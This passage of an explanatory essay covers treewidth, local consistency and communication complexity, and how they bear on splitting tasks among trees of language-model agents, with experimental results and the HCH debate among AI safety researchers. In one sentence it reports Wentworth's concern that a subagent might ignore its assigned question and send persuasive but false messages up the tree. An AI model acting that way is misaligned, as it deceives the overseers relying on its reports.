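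2. Take each assignment on the list that covers at most $k$ variables. If some further variable has no value that would give another assignment on the list, delete the assignment, along with every longer one that contains it.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. If the list is empty, the problem has no solution.

For fixed $k$, this takes polynomial time. An empty list proves that there is no solution, but a list can have entries even when there is no solution. For example, suppose we want to colour a triangle with two colours, and $k=1$. Any one vertex can have either colour, and any other vertex can then take the opposite colour, so the algorithm deletes nothing, although no valid colouring exists. With $k=2$, it checks all three vertices together and detects that there is no valid colouring.

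Kolaitis and Vardi showed in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Constraint Satisfaction* (2000) that the same test can be seen as a game between two players, the Spoiler and the Duplicator. The Spoiler places up to $k+1$ pebbles on variables, and the Duplicator must give each of these variables a value. The Spoiler wins if the values violate a constraint. The Spoiler can move a pebble to another variable, but if the old variable gets a pebble again, the Duplicator may give it a different value. The list ends up empty exactly when the Spoiler can always win.

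On a ring of five vertices with two colours, the Spoiler needs three pebbles to win. If the Duplicator colours vertex 1 red, the Spoiler keeps one pebble there and moves the other two round the ring, which forces vertex 2 to be blue, vertex 3 red, vertex 4 blue and vertex 5 red. The Duplicator then loses, because vertices 5 and 1 are neighbours and both are red. With only two pebbles, the Spoiler would have to take the pebble off vertex 1 on the way round, and the Duplicator could always choose a colour that differs from the other pebbled vertex.

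The Spoiler's strategy is a tree of agents. Each agent remembers at most $k+1$ variables and their values, guesses which variable to ask about next, and delegates every value the Duplicator could give. According to *The Propagation Depth of Local Consistency* (2014), the number of rounds the Spoiler needs equals the smallest depth of a proof built from such local checks.

### The exact reach of local checks

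Víctor Dalmau, Phokion Kolaitis and Moshe Vardi proved in 2002 that k-consistency always gives the right answer if the core of the problem, the smallest part that the whole problem can be mapped onto with its constraints preserved, has treewidth at most $k$. This follows from Freuder's condition for a search without dead ends: every assignment of up to $k$ variables that is still on the list extends to any further variable. A solver can therefore move from bag to bag, adding one variable at a time, until it has a complete solution.

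Atserias, Bulatov and Dalmau proved the exact converse in *On the power of k-consistency* (2007). If the core has treewidth above $k$, then for some choice of values and constraints the algorithm fails to detect that there is no solution. Grohe's theorem about polynomial time assumes FPT ≠ W[1], while this result needs no unproved assumption. It also gives the exact treewidth at which the method stops working, which Grohe's use of the grid-minor theorem can't do.

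Their proof puts a contradiction into the graph that can be moved away from the pebbles. Each edge must get a number, 0 or 1, so that the numbers on the edges at one special vertex add up to an odd total, and those at every other vertex add up to an even one. This is impossible because adding up the totals at all the vertices counts each edge twice, which gives an even number, while having exactly one odd total makes the sum odd. In the corresponding constraint problem on the original graph, each vertex is a variable whose value lists the numbers on its edges, and the values of neighbouring vertices must give the same number for the edge between them.

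The Duplicator can get the right total at every vertex but one, and can choose which vertex is wrong, because changing all the numbers along a path from the wrong vertex moves the error to the other end. The Spoiler wins only by putting a pebble on the error. This is the cops and robber game again, with the pebbles as cops and the error as the robber. On a graph of treewidth at least $k+1$, catching the robber takes at least $k+2$ cops, and the Spoiler has only $k+1$ pebbles. The Duplicator therefore moves the error as the robber would run, along paths that avoid the pebbled vertices, so the values already given don't have to change.

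*Beyond Hypertree Width* gives another way to see what the local checks miss. We can unroll a problem by making several copies of each variable, with constraints between copies that match the original ones. The Duplicator survives against $k$ pebbles exactly when every unrolled version of treewidth below $k$ has a solution. With two pebbles, these versions are trees or collections of trees. Unrolling a triangle can give a path of any length, A–B–C–A–B–C–…, and two colours are enough for any path. An agent that checks two vertices at a time therefore can't distinguish the triangle from the path.

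Deciding whether a problem's core has treewidth at most $k$ is NP-complete, even for fixed $k$. So deciding whether k-consistency gives the right answer for every choice of constraints is also NP-complete. Before this theorem, nobody knew whether any algorithm could decide the question about k-consistency.

### Constraints for which local checks are enough

For some kinds of constraint, including 2-SAT and Horn clauses, local checks work on every graph. They can fail for linear equations modulo 2, which the proof above uses to make the algorithm fail. Feder and Vardi conjectured that linear equations are essentially the only obstacle. Andrei Bulatov proved this in 2009, and Libor Barto and Marcin Kozik proved it independently.

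If local checks of some fixed size are enough to solve a problem, very small ones are too. Kozik (2018), in *Solving CSPs using weak local consistency*, cites a proof that a solver can look at three variables at a time and track which pairs of values remain possible, provided it also checks each constraint as a whole. *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (2026) describes an even simpler method that also works, called *singleton arc-consistency*. The solver tentatively gives one variable a value, then deletes values of other variables that no longer fit some constraint. If a variable has no values left, the solver rules out the tentative value and continues with the next one. This method needs memory proportional to the size of the problem and can run in quadratic time.

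If groups of three variables aren't enough, much larger groups don't help either. *Promise Constraint Satisfaction and Width* (2021) notes that, for any fixed set of constraint types, if the algorithm works with groups whose size grows more slowly than the number of variables $n$, it also works with groups of constant size. So even agents that each see $\sqrt{n}$ variables sometimes miss a contradiction in a system of linear equations. Some problems need groups that contain a fixed fraction of the variables.

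The same division determines whether a solver can cope when a few constraints must be violated. Barto and Kozik proved in *Robustly Solvable Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2015) that if local checks work for a set of constraint types, a polynomial-time algorithm can satisfy nearly all the constraints whenever some assignment does. The share it violates shrinks to zero as the smallest possible share does. Johan Håstad had shown that for linear equations modulo 2 with three variables each, satisfying noticeably more than half is NP-hard, even if some assignment satisfies 99% of them.

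Agents with small memories can solve every problem in P, including linear equations, if they ask about intermediate results of a computation instead of the values of variables. To solve linear equations exactly, they can ask for the number in a given row and column of the system after a given step of Gaussian elimination. In the simplest case, each such number depends on three numbers from the previous step, so an agent has to remember little more than a row, a column and a step. For 100 equations, a tree that follows this method directly could contain about $3^{100}$ agents.

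## Experiments with language models and people

The theorems so far concern agents that carry out an algorithm exactly. Language models and people make mistakes, lose track of long material, and often have to guess where to split a task. Only experiments can show whether treewidth predicts how well they do. Few such experiments exist, and most measure something related to treewidth instead of treewidth itself.

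### Splitting a task by tree decomposition

*An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, Columbia University, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply tree decompositions to language model tasks. Its method, ACONIC, turns a task into a constraint satisfaction problem, computes a tree decomposition with standard software, and uses the bags to decide what to show the model.

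Their example is a scheduling task in which Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Alice and Charlie are free in the morning and the afternoon, but Bob only in the afternoon. Each combination of person, time and place has a yes-or-no variable. The constraints require each meeting to happen exactly once and forbid Alice from attending both at the same time. If the model puts Charlie in the afternoon, Bob has no slot left.

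The main test used SATBench, a set of logic puzzles, each a satisfiability formula rewritten as a story. The model assigns true or false to the variables over several rounds. In every round it gets the story, a key that matches the story to the variables, the current violation, and a list of clauses. The two conditions differ only in this list. The baseline, called chain of thought, includes every clause, while ACONIC includes only the clauses in the bag that covers the violated clause.

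ACONIC raised the share of puzzles solved from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama-3-70B and from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude attempted only a random half of the puzzles. But Llama also reached 34.8% with Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the most promising, without using the constraint graph. ACONIC's clearer advantage over Tree of Thoughts is that it uses fewer tokens. On a smaller sample covering a range of treewidths, it used about 19,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 210,000 for Tree of Thoughts. ACONIC also solved slightly more of that sample (29.3% against 26.8%), but the percentages fit a sample of 41 puzzles, which would make the difference a single puzzle.

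Zhou and colleagues also tested ACONIC on Spider, where the task is to turn a question in English into a database query. The vertices of the graph are the database's tables, and an edge joins two tables if one refers to the other. The model gets one bag of tables at a time, along with the pieces of the query it has already written, and a final step merges the pieces. ACONIC's accuracy was 56.09%, compared with 50.68% for Tree of Thoughts. Some of this gain may not come from tree decomposition, because ACONIC first discards irrelevant tables while Tree of Thoughts gets all of them.

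The SATBench experiment suggests that models do better when someone points them to the right small group of constraints. It doesn't test a bounded-context agent, because the model still gets the whole story, which describes all the constraints. It also doesn't test dynamic programming, because the model passes no tables between bags. Instead, the model repairs one violation at a time, and a repair in one bag can violate a clause in another.

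Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary constraint solver can solve the SATBench puzzles directly and that simple path-finding can connect the database tables. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones do much better without any decomposition. In *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured accuracies between 80% and 98% for four models on 200 SATBench puzzles, although they didn't make the models build an assignment round by round.

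Hong and colleagues, who work in the same group at Columbia, wanted to predict which problems a model would get wrong. They used seven benchmarks of logic, mathematics and optimization. A language model lists each problem's variables and constraints, and an ordinary program turns the list into a graph. On 200 Hamiltonian path puzzles, this method got 185 right, compared with 136 when the language model had to produce the graph itself.

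Each predictor's score is how often it ranks a random correct response above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method that ignored the graph scored 0.691. A predictor using 41 simple features of the graph and its constraints scored 0.703, and one using a neural network that processes the whole graph scored 0.730. The structure of the constraints therefore adds some information, but not much. The 41 features include the graph's density and number of independent cycles, but not its treewidth.

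One pair of puzzles shows a limit of treewidth and similar measures. Both puzzles give the same six clues about the finishing order of seven golfers, so their constraints have the same treewidth. The first question is who came last, which one clue states outright. The second is who came second to last, which takes several clues to work out. The model Qwen3.5-9B answered the first correctly ten times out of ten and never answered the second correctly.

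### Bridge edges and subagents

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) build a graph from the steps an agent takes instead of from a list of constraints. Each step is a vertex, and an edge joins an earlier step to a later one if the later step would go noticeably worse without the earlier one's result. A *bridge edge* is an edge whose removal disconnects the graph. Removing all the bridge edges leaves pieces that the bridges had connected in a tree, and a separate agent can handle each piece.

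A bridge edge is a separator with only one link across it, a far stricter condition than small treewidth. In the nine-edge example, the only bridge is FG, so under this rule a second agent would take G and the first would keep the other six vertices. Vertex D also separates the graph, but two edges connect it to each side, so none of them is a bridge. Adding the edge AG leaves no bridges, although the treewidth is still only 3. A ring of a million steps has no bridges and treewidth 2. A task without bridges may still divide well if the agents can pass on two or three results instead of one.

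The full graph exists only once the task is finished, so an orchestrator has to predict where the bridges will be. Yuan and colleagues propose SAIGE, a method for doing this. When exactly one later step seems to need the current step's result, and that link looks like a bridge, the agent starts a subagent for the rest of the subtask and waits for it. Otherwise it continues alone. Agents look up earlier results only when they need them. In the main experiments, every multi-agent method could use at most four agents, and subagents couldn't create their own.

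The table compares SAIGE with a single agent and with three generic multi-agent methods, on four benchmarks. Each score is out of 100.

| Benchmark | Model | One agent | Generic methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole code repository) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
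| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

On the two programming benchmarks, every generic method did worse than a single agent, and SAIGE roughly matched one. On research and everyday tasks, delegation usually helped, and SAIGE did best.

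Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the structure of programming tasks, where a step often depends on many steps from much earlier, so there are few bridges. In one task, agents had to compile the game Doom for a simulated processor. The split left out one dependency, from the simulator's memory layout to the build settings. One agent kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem, while another kept rebuilding the program and waiting for a version that worked.

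Adding agents helped only up to a point. The everyday tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, enough to split a task into just under four pieces. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE's score on these tasks rose from 62.5 with two agents to 71.8 with four, then fell to 64.0 with six, while token use almost doubled. Letting subagents create their own subagents reduced the four-agent score to 66.4. A deep tree of agents in the style of HCH seems to be a bad idea for tasks like these.

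The scores are better established than the explanation for them, because programming differs from everyday tasks in many ways besides its number of bridges, and nobody has varied that number while keeping the kind of task the same.

### The costs of attention and handoffs

A single agent working on a long task tends to become less reliable as its context grows. Splitting the task among agents gives each a fresh context, but information may be lost at each handoff. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) weigh these two problems against each other in a simple model.

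Let $g(c)$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that a step succeeds when the context holds $c$ tokens. Adding up $g$ over all the steps then gives the negative logarithm of the probability that they all succeed. Every step adds $k$ tokens to the context, so a single agent's $g$ keeps rising. When a new agent takes over, it starts from a note of $s$ tokens, and the handoff adds a loss of $h$. If $g$ doesn't depend on the length of the context, splitting never helps. If $g$ rises by $\lambda$ per token and each agent performs one step, splitting wins on tasks with more than

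$$\frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

steps. Suppose a step adds 400 tokens, a note has 300, each token adds 0.000005 to $g$, and a handoff costs 0.02, or roughly a 2% chance of failure. Splitting then pays from 22 steps onwards.

To test the model, Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, keep the running balance of a ledger. Some entries cancel or release an amount from up to 12 entries earlier and identify it only by a reference number, so the agent has to remember the amount. One system used a single agent throughout. The other started a new agent every five entries and gave it a note listing the balance, the open holds and the last 12 transactions.

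The single agent got 2.7% of entries wrong when its context was under 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was over 36,000. Length alone doesn't explain the increase, because the same model's arithmetic hardly got worse in a separate test with up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text, whereas in the ledger it needed the earlier material. At the longest length in the separate test, however, the model left out the requested answer line in a quarter of its responses.

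From the single agent's error rates and a separate measurement of the handoff loss, Anchan and Sen predicted how often each system would process a whole ledger correctly. (They left out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong.)

| Entries | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | New agent every five entries, predicted | New agent every five entries, observed |
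|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The model predicted the winner each time, but it also predicted that splitting would start to help at 10 entries, and the experiment included no ledger that short. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) had earlier found such a crossover in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, where they asked Llama 3 70B to take one letter from each word in a list and join the letters. Splitting the list didn't help with fewer than 20 words but clearly helped with 50. The words are independent, so the list can be split at any length, but on short lists the extra steps of splitting and merging introduce more errors than they prevent.

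The ledger also has an easy structure. However long it gets, a short note contains everything the next agent needs, just as a list of ten values was enough between workers on the chain of 100 constraints. But the split system's success rate fell from 69% to 11% as the ledger grew from 20 entries to 100, because small errors accumulated, which treewidth doesn't account for.

Treewidth may affect the handoff loss, though. The loss per handoff was 0.077 with notes of about 137 tokens and 0.015 with notes of about 255 tokens. A task with larger separators has more to pass on, so it should need longer notes or lose more at each handoff. Anchan and Sen varied the length of the notes but not how much the next agent needed to know.

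They also cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which the benefit of splitting a task depended heavily on who chose the split. One task was to track several investors' transactions through long price tables. The investors don't affect each other, and an expert's split, with separate agents for each investor, raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Six automated frameworks gained at most 6.6 points. The expert's split barely helped the older GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it couldn't reliably do even the small pieces.

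### A million steps without an error

If handoffs lose no information and each step is reliable enough, a chain of agents can be extremely long. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving 20 disks takes at least $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Reasoning models working in a single context had mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

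Each call to a language model in the MAKER system makes one move. The call receives the current position of the disks and returns a move and the new position. It gets no history, so its context is as short at the millionth move as at the first.

To correct errors, the system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

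$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

If $p$ is 99%, the system makes about one error per million moves with a lead of three votes. With a lead of four, it makes about one per 96 million, so the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. To make shared errors less likely, MAKER also discards answers that are badly formatted or show other warning signs, since these often contain reasoning mistakes too. It completed the million moves without an error, using relatively small models that don't reason at length before answering.

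In terms of tree decompositions, the task is a path whose separators are the positions of the 20 disks. There are $3^{20}$ ways to put 20 disks on three pegs, so a full table for one separator would have about 3.5 billion rows. MAKER doesn't use this table, because known rules determine the best move from each position without any search. Each message is a single row that gives the peg for each disk. The experiment shows that models can execute a very long plan in tiny pieces when someone has already defined the steps. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to find a good decomposition automatically.

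### Training a model to delegate

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) comes closer to a tree of agents that chooses its own splits. Each agent can hold only 8,000 tokens and has two tools. One reads part of a document, and the other starts a fresh copy of the agent with any instructions and returns the copy's answer.

Untrained models used these tools badly. Some tried to read the whole document in one context. Others passed the original question unchanged to a copy of themselves, and HCH would never finish if it did this. Claude Opus 4.6 delegated too much, creating huge trees of subagents that cost more than $300 on a test of 100 questions.

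Sandlund therefore trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on examples of good delegation. When the order of the text doesn't matter, as in counting, each agent splits its part in half between two subagents and combines their answers. When the order matters, an agent reads one piece, updates a running result, and passes that result and the rest of the document to the next agent. The first pattern corresponds to a branching tree decomposition and the second to a path decomposition.

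The trained model was compared with GPT-5.4, which received the entire document in a context of up to a million tokens. OOLONG-synth, one of the two benchmarks, asks questions that require combining information from the whole document:

| Document length in tokens | GPT-5.4, whole document | Trained model, 8,000 tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.718 | 0.606 |
| 40,000 | 0.600 | 0.535 |
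| 80,000 | 0.539 | 0.561 |
| 160,000 | 0.556 | 0.464 |
| 320,000 | 0.479 | 0.470 |

With only 30 questions per length, the individual differences are not very reliable, but the much smaller model lost less as documents grew.

The other benchmark, RULER, shows what kinds of question suit this approach. The trained model found sentences hidden in a document every time, even at 320,000 tokens. When it had to identify the most common words, its score dropped from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000. An agent that finds a hidden sentence only needs to report that sentence. But a word can be among the most common overall without standing out in any one part, so an exact answer may require each agent to report counts for many words. The trained model used shorter summaries, which lost the necessary information.

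*Recursive language models*, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, handle long documents by writing code. The document stays in a programming environment, where the model can run searches, call itself on parts of the text, and view short results. Sandlund reports that this approach was better than ordinary use of the same models at finding and combining information, even when the document fit in the context window. Because a program can store intermediate results, this system is less restricted than a tree of agents that only exchange answers.

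### People choosing between goals

*The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems* (Reichman, Lieder and colleagues, 2023) reports the best controlled experiments on treewidth, which involved people. Participants received a network of 24 activities and 24 goals, in which an edge meant that an activity, such as working out at the gym, would achieve a goal, such as getting fit. In the first and third experiments, the task was to achieve every goal with as few activities as possible. In the second, it was to achieve as many goals as possible with five activities. Both problems are NP-hard in general.

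There were 20 networks, all with 48 vertices, 96 edges, and four edges at each vertex. Most were made by taking a network of low treewidth and reconnecting some of its edges at random, which raised the treewidth without changing the size. Their treewidths ranged from 5 to 14. Across the three experiments, the researchers recruited 1,800 people online and gave each person one network.

In the first experiment, more than 90% of participants found an optimal solution at treewidth 5, but only about 30% did at treewidth 14. They were about equally motivated on networks of higher treewidth and didn't take significantly longer. The effect remained in the third experiment, which replaced the drawing of the network with a list of the goals each activity achieves, so it wasn't only due to some drawings looking more tangled.

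Treewidth was not the only measure that predicted performance. This table gives the correlation between each measure and the share of people who found an optimal solution:

| Measure of the network | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treewidth | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.76 |
| Edge expansion | −0.46 | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Spectral gap (another measure of expansion) | −0.63 | −0.48 | −0.71 |
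| Average distance between vertices | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Number of ways to reach an optimal solution | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The last measure counts the orders in which someone could add activities one at a time and end up with an optimal solution. In the second experiment, every solution has five activities and therefore 120 possible orders, so the measure is 120 times the number of optimal solutions. It predicted success better than treewidth did. People may have done well on some networks simply because those networks had more optimal solutions.

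The data from only 20 networks can't separate these explanations, because reconnecting edges at random tends to raise treewidth and expansion and shorten distances at the same time. Reichman and colleagues suggest that simple strategies, such as always picking the activity that achieves the most remaining goals, work better on tree-like networks. They don't think that people compute tree decompositions. Participants worked alone with the whole network in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show how treewidth affects people who each see only part of it.

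### Varying treewidth at a fixed size

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment with current language models, varying treewidth while holding problem size fixed. Zhou and colleagues plotted success against treewidth and the number of bags, and found that models could handle higher treewidth when there were fewer bags, and vice versa. But their models are old and their puzzles differed in size. Hong and colleagues used current models but didn't compute treewidth.

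Other benchmarks vary only the size of the graph. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on graphs with 10 to 10,000 vertices. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote code to answer the questions, its accuracy fell from 87.3% on the smallest graphs to 50.2% on the largest. Nearly all of that drop came from runs that exceeded the context limit, crashed or produced no output. Without those runs, accuracy on the largest graphs was 86.0%.

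A proper test would use networks like those of Reichman and colleagues, but large enough to challenge current models and matched for number of solutions. Models would solve each network both alone and as a tree of agents, where each agent sees one bag and the agents exchange notes of limited length. If treewidth matters as the theory suggests, the agents should need longer notes as treewidth rises among networks of the same size.

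## Whether an open-ended task has a treewidth

Treewidth is a property of a graph. A Sudoku comes with variables and constraints that determine its graph, but a research question or a design brief doesn't. Somebody has to choose the variables before such a task can have a treewidth. Even for a fully specified problem, that choice can greatly change the treewidth.

### One condition, several graphs

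Suppose an even number of the 100 yes-or-no variables $X_1, \dots, X_{100}$ must be true. Written as a single constraint, this joins every pair of variables, so the treewidth is 99. Now add a helper variable $S_i$ for each $i$ that records whether the number of true variables among the first $i$ is even or odd. Each $S_i$ depends only on $S_{i-1}$ and $X_i$, so a row of bags $\{S_{i-1}, X_i, S_i\}$ covers the graph and the width is 2. Both versions allow the same assignments of the original 100 variables.

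Parity is an extreme case, because it takes $2^{99}$ clauses to write without helper variables. Mengel and Wallon (2019), in *Graph Width Measures for CNF-Encodings with Auxiliary Variables*, give an example that is short without them. To require that at most one of $n$ variables is true, one clause per pair of variables is enough. Those clauses join every pair, so the treewidth is $n-1$.

No other set of clauses expressing the same condition on the same variables has smaller treewidth. The condition allows all the variables to be false and allows any one of them to be true, so every clause must contain at least two negated variables. If no clause negated both $X_i$ and $X_j$, then making only those two variables true would satisfy every clause, although the condition forbids it. Every pair of variables must therefore share a clause.

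With helper variables that record whether any of the first $i$ variables is true, the width is again 2. People do the same without thinking. If 100 people in a queue want at most one of them to volunteer, each needs to hear only from the person in front whether anyone has volunteered yet.

A formula's treewidth also depends on which type of graph represents it. Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *A canonical generalization of OBDD* that a formula's constraint graph can have treewidth $n-1$ while its incidence graph, which has vertices for clauses as well as variables, has treewidth 1. A single clause on $n$ variables is an example. But earlier work, which Mengel and Wallon cite, had shown that the two treewidths differ by at most a constant factor if we choose the best encoding for each type of graph. The smallest treewidth over all encodings therefore describes the condition better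 than the treewidth of any one encoding. To show that this minimum is large, we need an argument that covers every encoding.

### What has to cross a cut

*Communication complexity*, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1979, provides such an argument. Alice knows the values of some of the variables and Bob knows the rest. Both know the condition and want to find out whether it holds. Communication complexity counts the bits they exchange in the worst case, but not any computing they do on their own. The definition doesn't use clauses, graphs or helper variables.

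For parity, one bit is enough, because Alice can tell Bob whether she has an even or odd number of true variables. The standard hard example is equality, where Alice and Bob each have a string of $n$ bits and want to know whether the strings match. *Tight Bounds for the Randomized and Quantum Communication Complexities of Equality* (2021) gives the exact number of bits they must exchange without randomness as $n$, so Alice can do no better than send her whole string.

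To see why, suppose Alice and Bob have the same conversation when both hold string $x$ as when both hold a different string $y$. If Alice holds $x$ and Bob holds $y$, each sees the same messages and replies as before, so they wrongly conclude that the strings match. Each of the $2^n$ strings therefore needs its own conversation, and the longest of these must take at least $n$ bits.

If only Alice sends a message, its length depends on how many different situations she can leave Bob in. For conditions on 100 variables, with 50 on each side, the counts are:

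| Condition | What Alice holds | Situations Bob could face | Bits Alice sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number true | Any 50 variables | 2 | 1 |
| At most one true | Any 50 variables | 3 | 2 |
| Two 50-bit strings are equal | One whole string | $2^{50}$ | 50 |
| Two 50-bit strings are equal | The first half of both strings | 2 | 1 |

These counts depend only on the condition and the cut. Capelli and colleagues use such counts to determine the size of their diagrams, which represent conditions. Simone Bova and Stefan Szeider proved in *Circuit Treewidth, Sentential Decision, and Query Compilation* (2017) that a family of conditions has circuits of bounded treewidth exactly when a width defined from the conditions themselves is bounded. In this sense, a fully specified condition has something like a treewidth of its own.

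Mengel and Wallon also proved a lower bound on the treewidth of every formula that encodes a given function, whatever helper variables it uses. The bound comes from a communication game in which the variables are divided between two players, Alice and Bob, with at least a third going to each. Someone who knows all the values sends both players a hint, and each checks it against their own variables. Up to a constant factor, the treewidth is at least the number of bits this takes under the division that needs the fewest. Small treewidth makes a short hint possible because the formula then has a structured circuit with few gates at some balanced division, and the hint only has to identify one of those gates.

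The bound uses the best cut because a bad cut can make an easy task look indivisible. Suppose two proofreaders have to check that two copies of a 400-page contract are identical. If each takes one copy, they may have to read the whole text to each other. If one takes pages 1 to 200 of both copies and the other takes the rest, each only has to report yes or no.

Even with the bad cut, Alice and Bob need far less communication if they accept a small risk of error. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), describe the method. Alice and Bob share a list of coin flips, one for each position, and each works out the parity of their own string over the positions that came up heads. The parities always match if the strings are equal, and differ with probability one half if they are not. Comparing 20 such parities leaves less than a one in a million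 chance of missing a difference, however long the strings are. If they can't share coin flips in advance, they need about $\log n$ bits.

Randomness doesn't always help this much. If Alice and Bob have diaries with $n$ slots each and want to know whether some slot is free in both, they have to exchange a number of bits proportional to $n$, even if they can tolerate frequent errors.

Exchanging messages back and forth can also take far fewer bits than sending a single message. In one of Roughgarden's examples, Alice and Bob both know who is friends with whom among a million people. Alice has a group who are all friends with each other, Bob has a group in which no two people are friends, and they want to know whether someone is in both. A single message from Alice would need bits in proportion to the number of people.

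Alice and Bob can take turns naming people. Alice names a member of her group who is friends with fewer than half of the people. If that person isn't in Bob's group, they can ignore everyone except that person's friends, because the rest of Alice's group must be among them. If Alice has nobody to name, Bob names a member of his group who is friends with at least half, and if that person isn't in Alice's group, they ignore that person's friends. If neither can name anyone, the groups don't overlap. Each round at least halves the number of people left, so the conversation takes fewer than a thousand bits. An agent that can ask follow-up questions, as in HCH, may need much less information than one that receives a single report.

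None of this gives a design brief a treewidth. Communication complexity doesn't depend on the encoding, but it requires a list of inputs and a precise condition they must satisfy. A client who wants a building to feel welcoming has supplied neither. We can still ask, for any proposed division of the work, how much each side would have to tell the other.

### Dependencies that appear during the work

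It may be impossible to answer that question before the work starts. A variant of the equality problem shows how this can happen even when everything is specified. Suppose the two strings run round two rings, and an extra input specifies how far to turn the second ring before comparing the strings. For any division of the positions that puts at least a third on each side, some rotation puts about four ninths or more of the matching pairs on opposite sides. Mengel and Wallon's bound then implies that every encoding has treewidth at least proportional to $n$. But once the rotation is known, the problem splits into $n$ separate pairs. A tree of agents could solve it easily if the top agent reads the rotation before handing out any work.

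In open-ended work, there may be no single input that reveals the dependencies. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, raised this objection to factored cognition in 2020. He compares a person's understanding to a huge number of small routines, each triggered by situations where it applies. A programmer may believe that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, and remember that file paths are an exception only when a file path comes up. A colleague might sit silently through most of a meeting, then point out that they tried the proposed idea last week and it failed. Byrnes argues that in factored cognition the colleague would present a report and leave, so nobody would hear the warning.

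In graph terms, the colleague's experience and a decision were joined by an edge that nobody had thought of when they divided the work. An agent can go back and ask about such a connection, but only if it suspects there is one.

Byrnes later gave an example from his own engineering work. He grants that ten people can design a more complex device than any one of them could, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge of the project. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm. He expects the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time on it. A tree decomposition of such a project would have large bags, because so many decisions affect each other. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that steps in programming tasks often depend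 on many earlier steps.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a broader case in 2022, in a post he described as an uncharitable rant and harsher than his considered view. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and argues that everyday experience of companies shows how badly people divide intellectual work. For instance, a business owner who knows contract law will usually get a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because the owner can't easily explain everything the lawyer would need to know. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and Wentworth thinks they still have no good general solution.

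Wentworth also cites an experiment by Ought, in which people tackled programming puzzles in relay. Each had a few minutes to work and write notes in a shared document before the next person took over. According to a participant, people spent most of their time catching up and often repeated each other's work. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone.

This is good evidence that taking over half-finished thinking takes a lot of effort. It is weaker evidence about decomposition, because participants passed on the whole puzzle instead of subproblems, and splitting a puzzle that one person can solve in a few minutes helps little. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had predicted much the same outcome before the experiment. He thought a relay would have a better chance if each person had 30 minutes, even on somewhat harder problems.

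Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, replied that human organisations may fail for reasons that wouldn't apply to copies of one person. Economists mostly explain the inefficiency of organisations by their members' conflicting interests. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing. He also expects a problem in a large tree that good intentions don't prevent. Someone far down might ignore their question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, people pass it up whether or not it is true, so the messages that reach the top will tend to be the most persuasive of an enormous number.

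Shah also pointed out that a million copies of one model can all use a sophisticated procedure that developers worked out once, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if so much depends on the procedure, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now. A better procedure might get agents to share more, or to check more often for surprises. But the agents still wouldn't know in advance which facts will matter to whom, so Byrnes's objection stands.

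### When a good split exists but is hard to find

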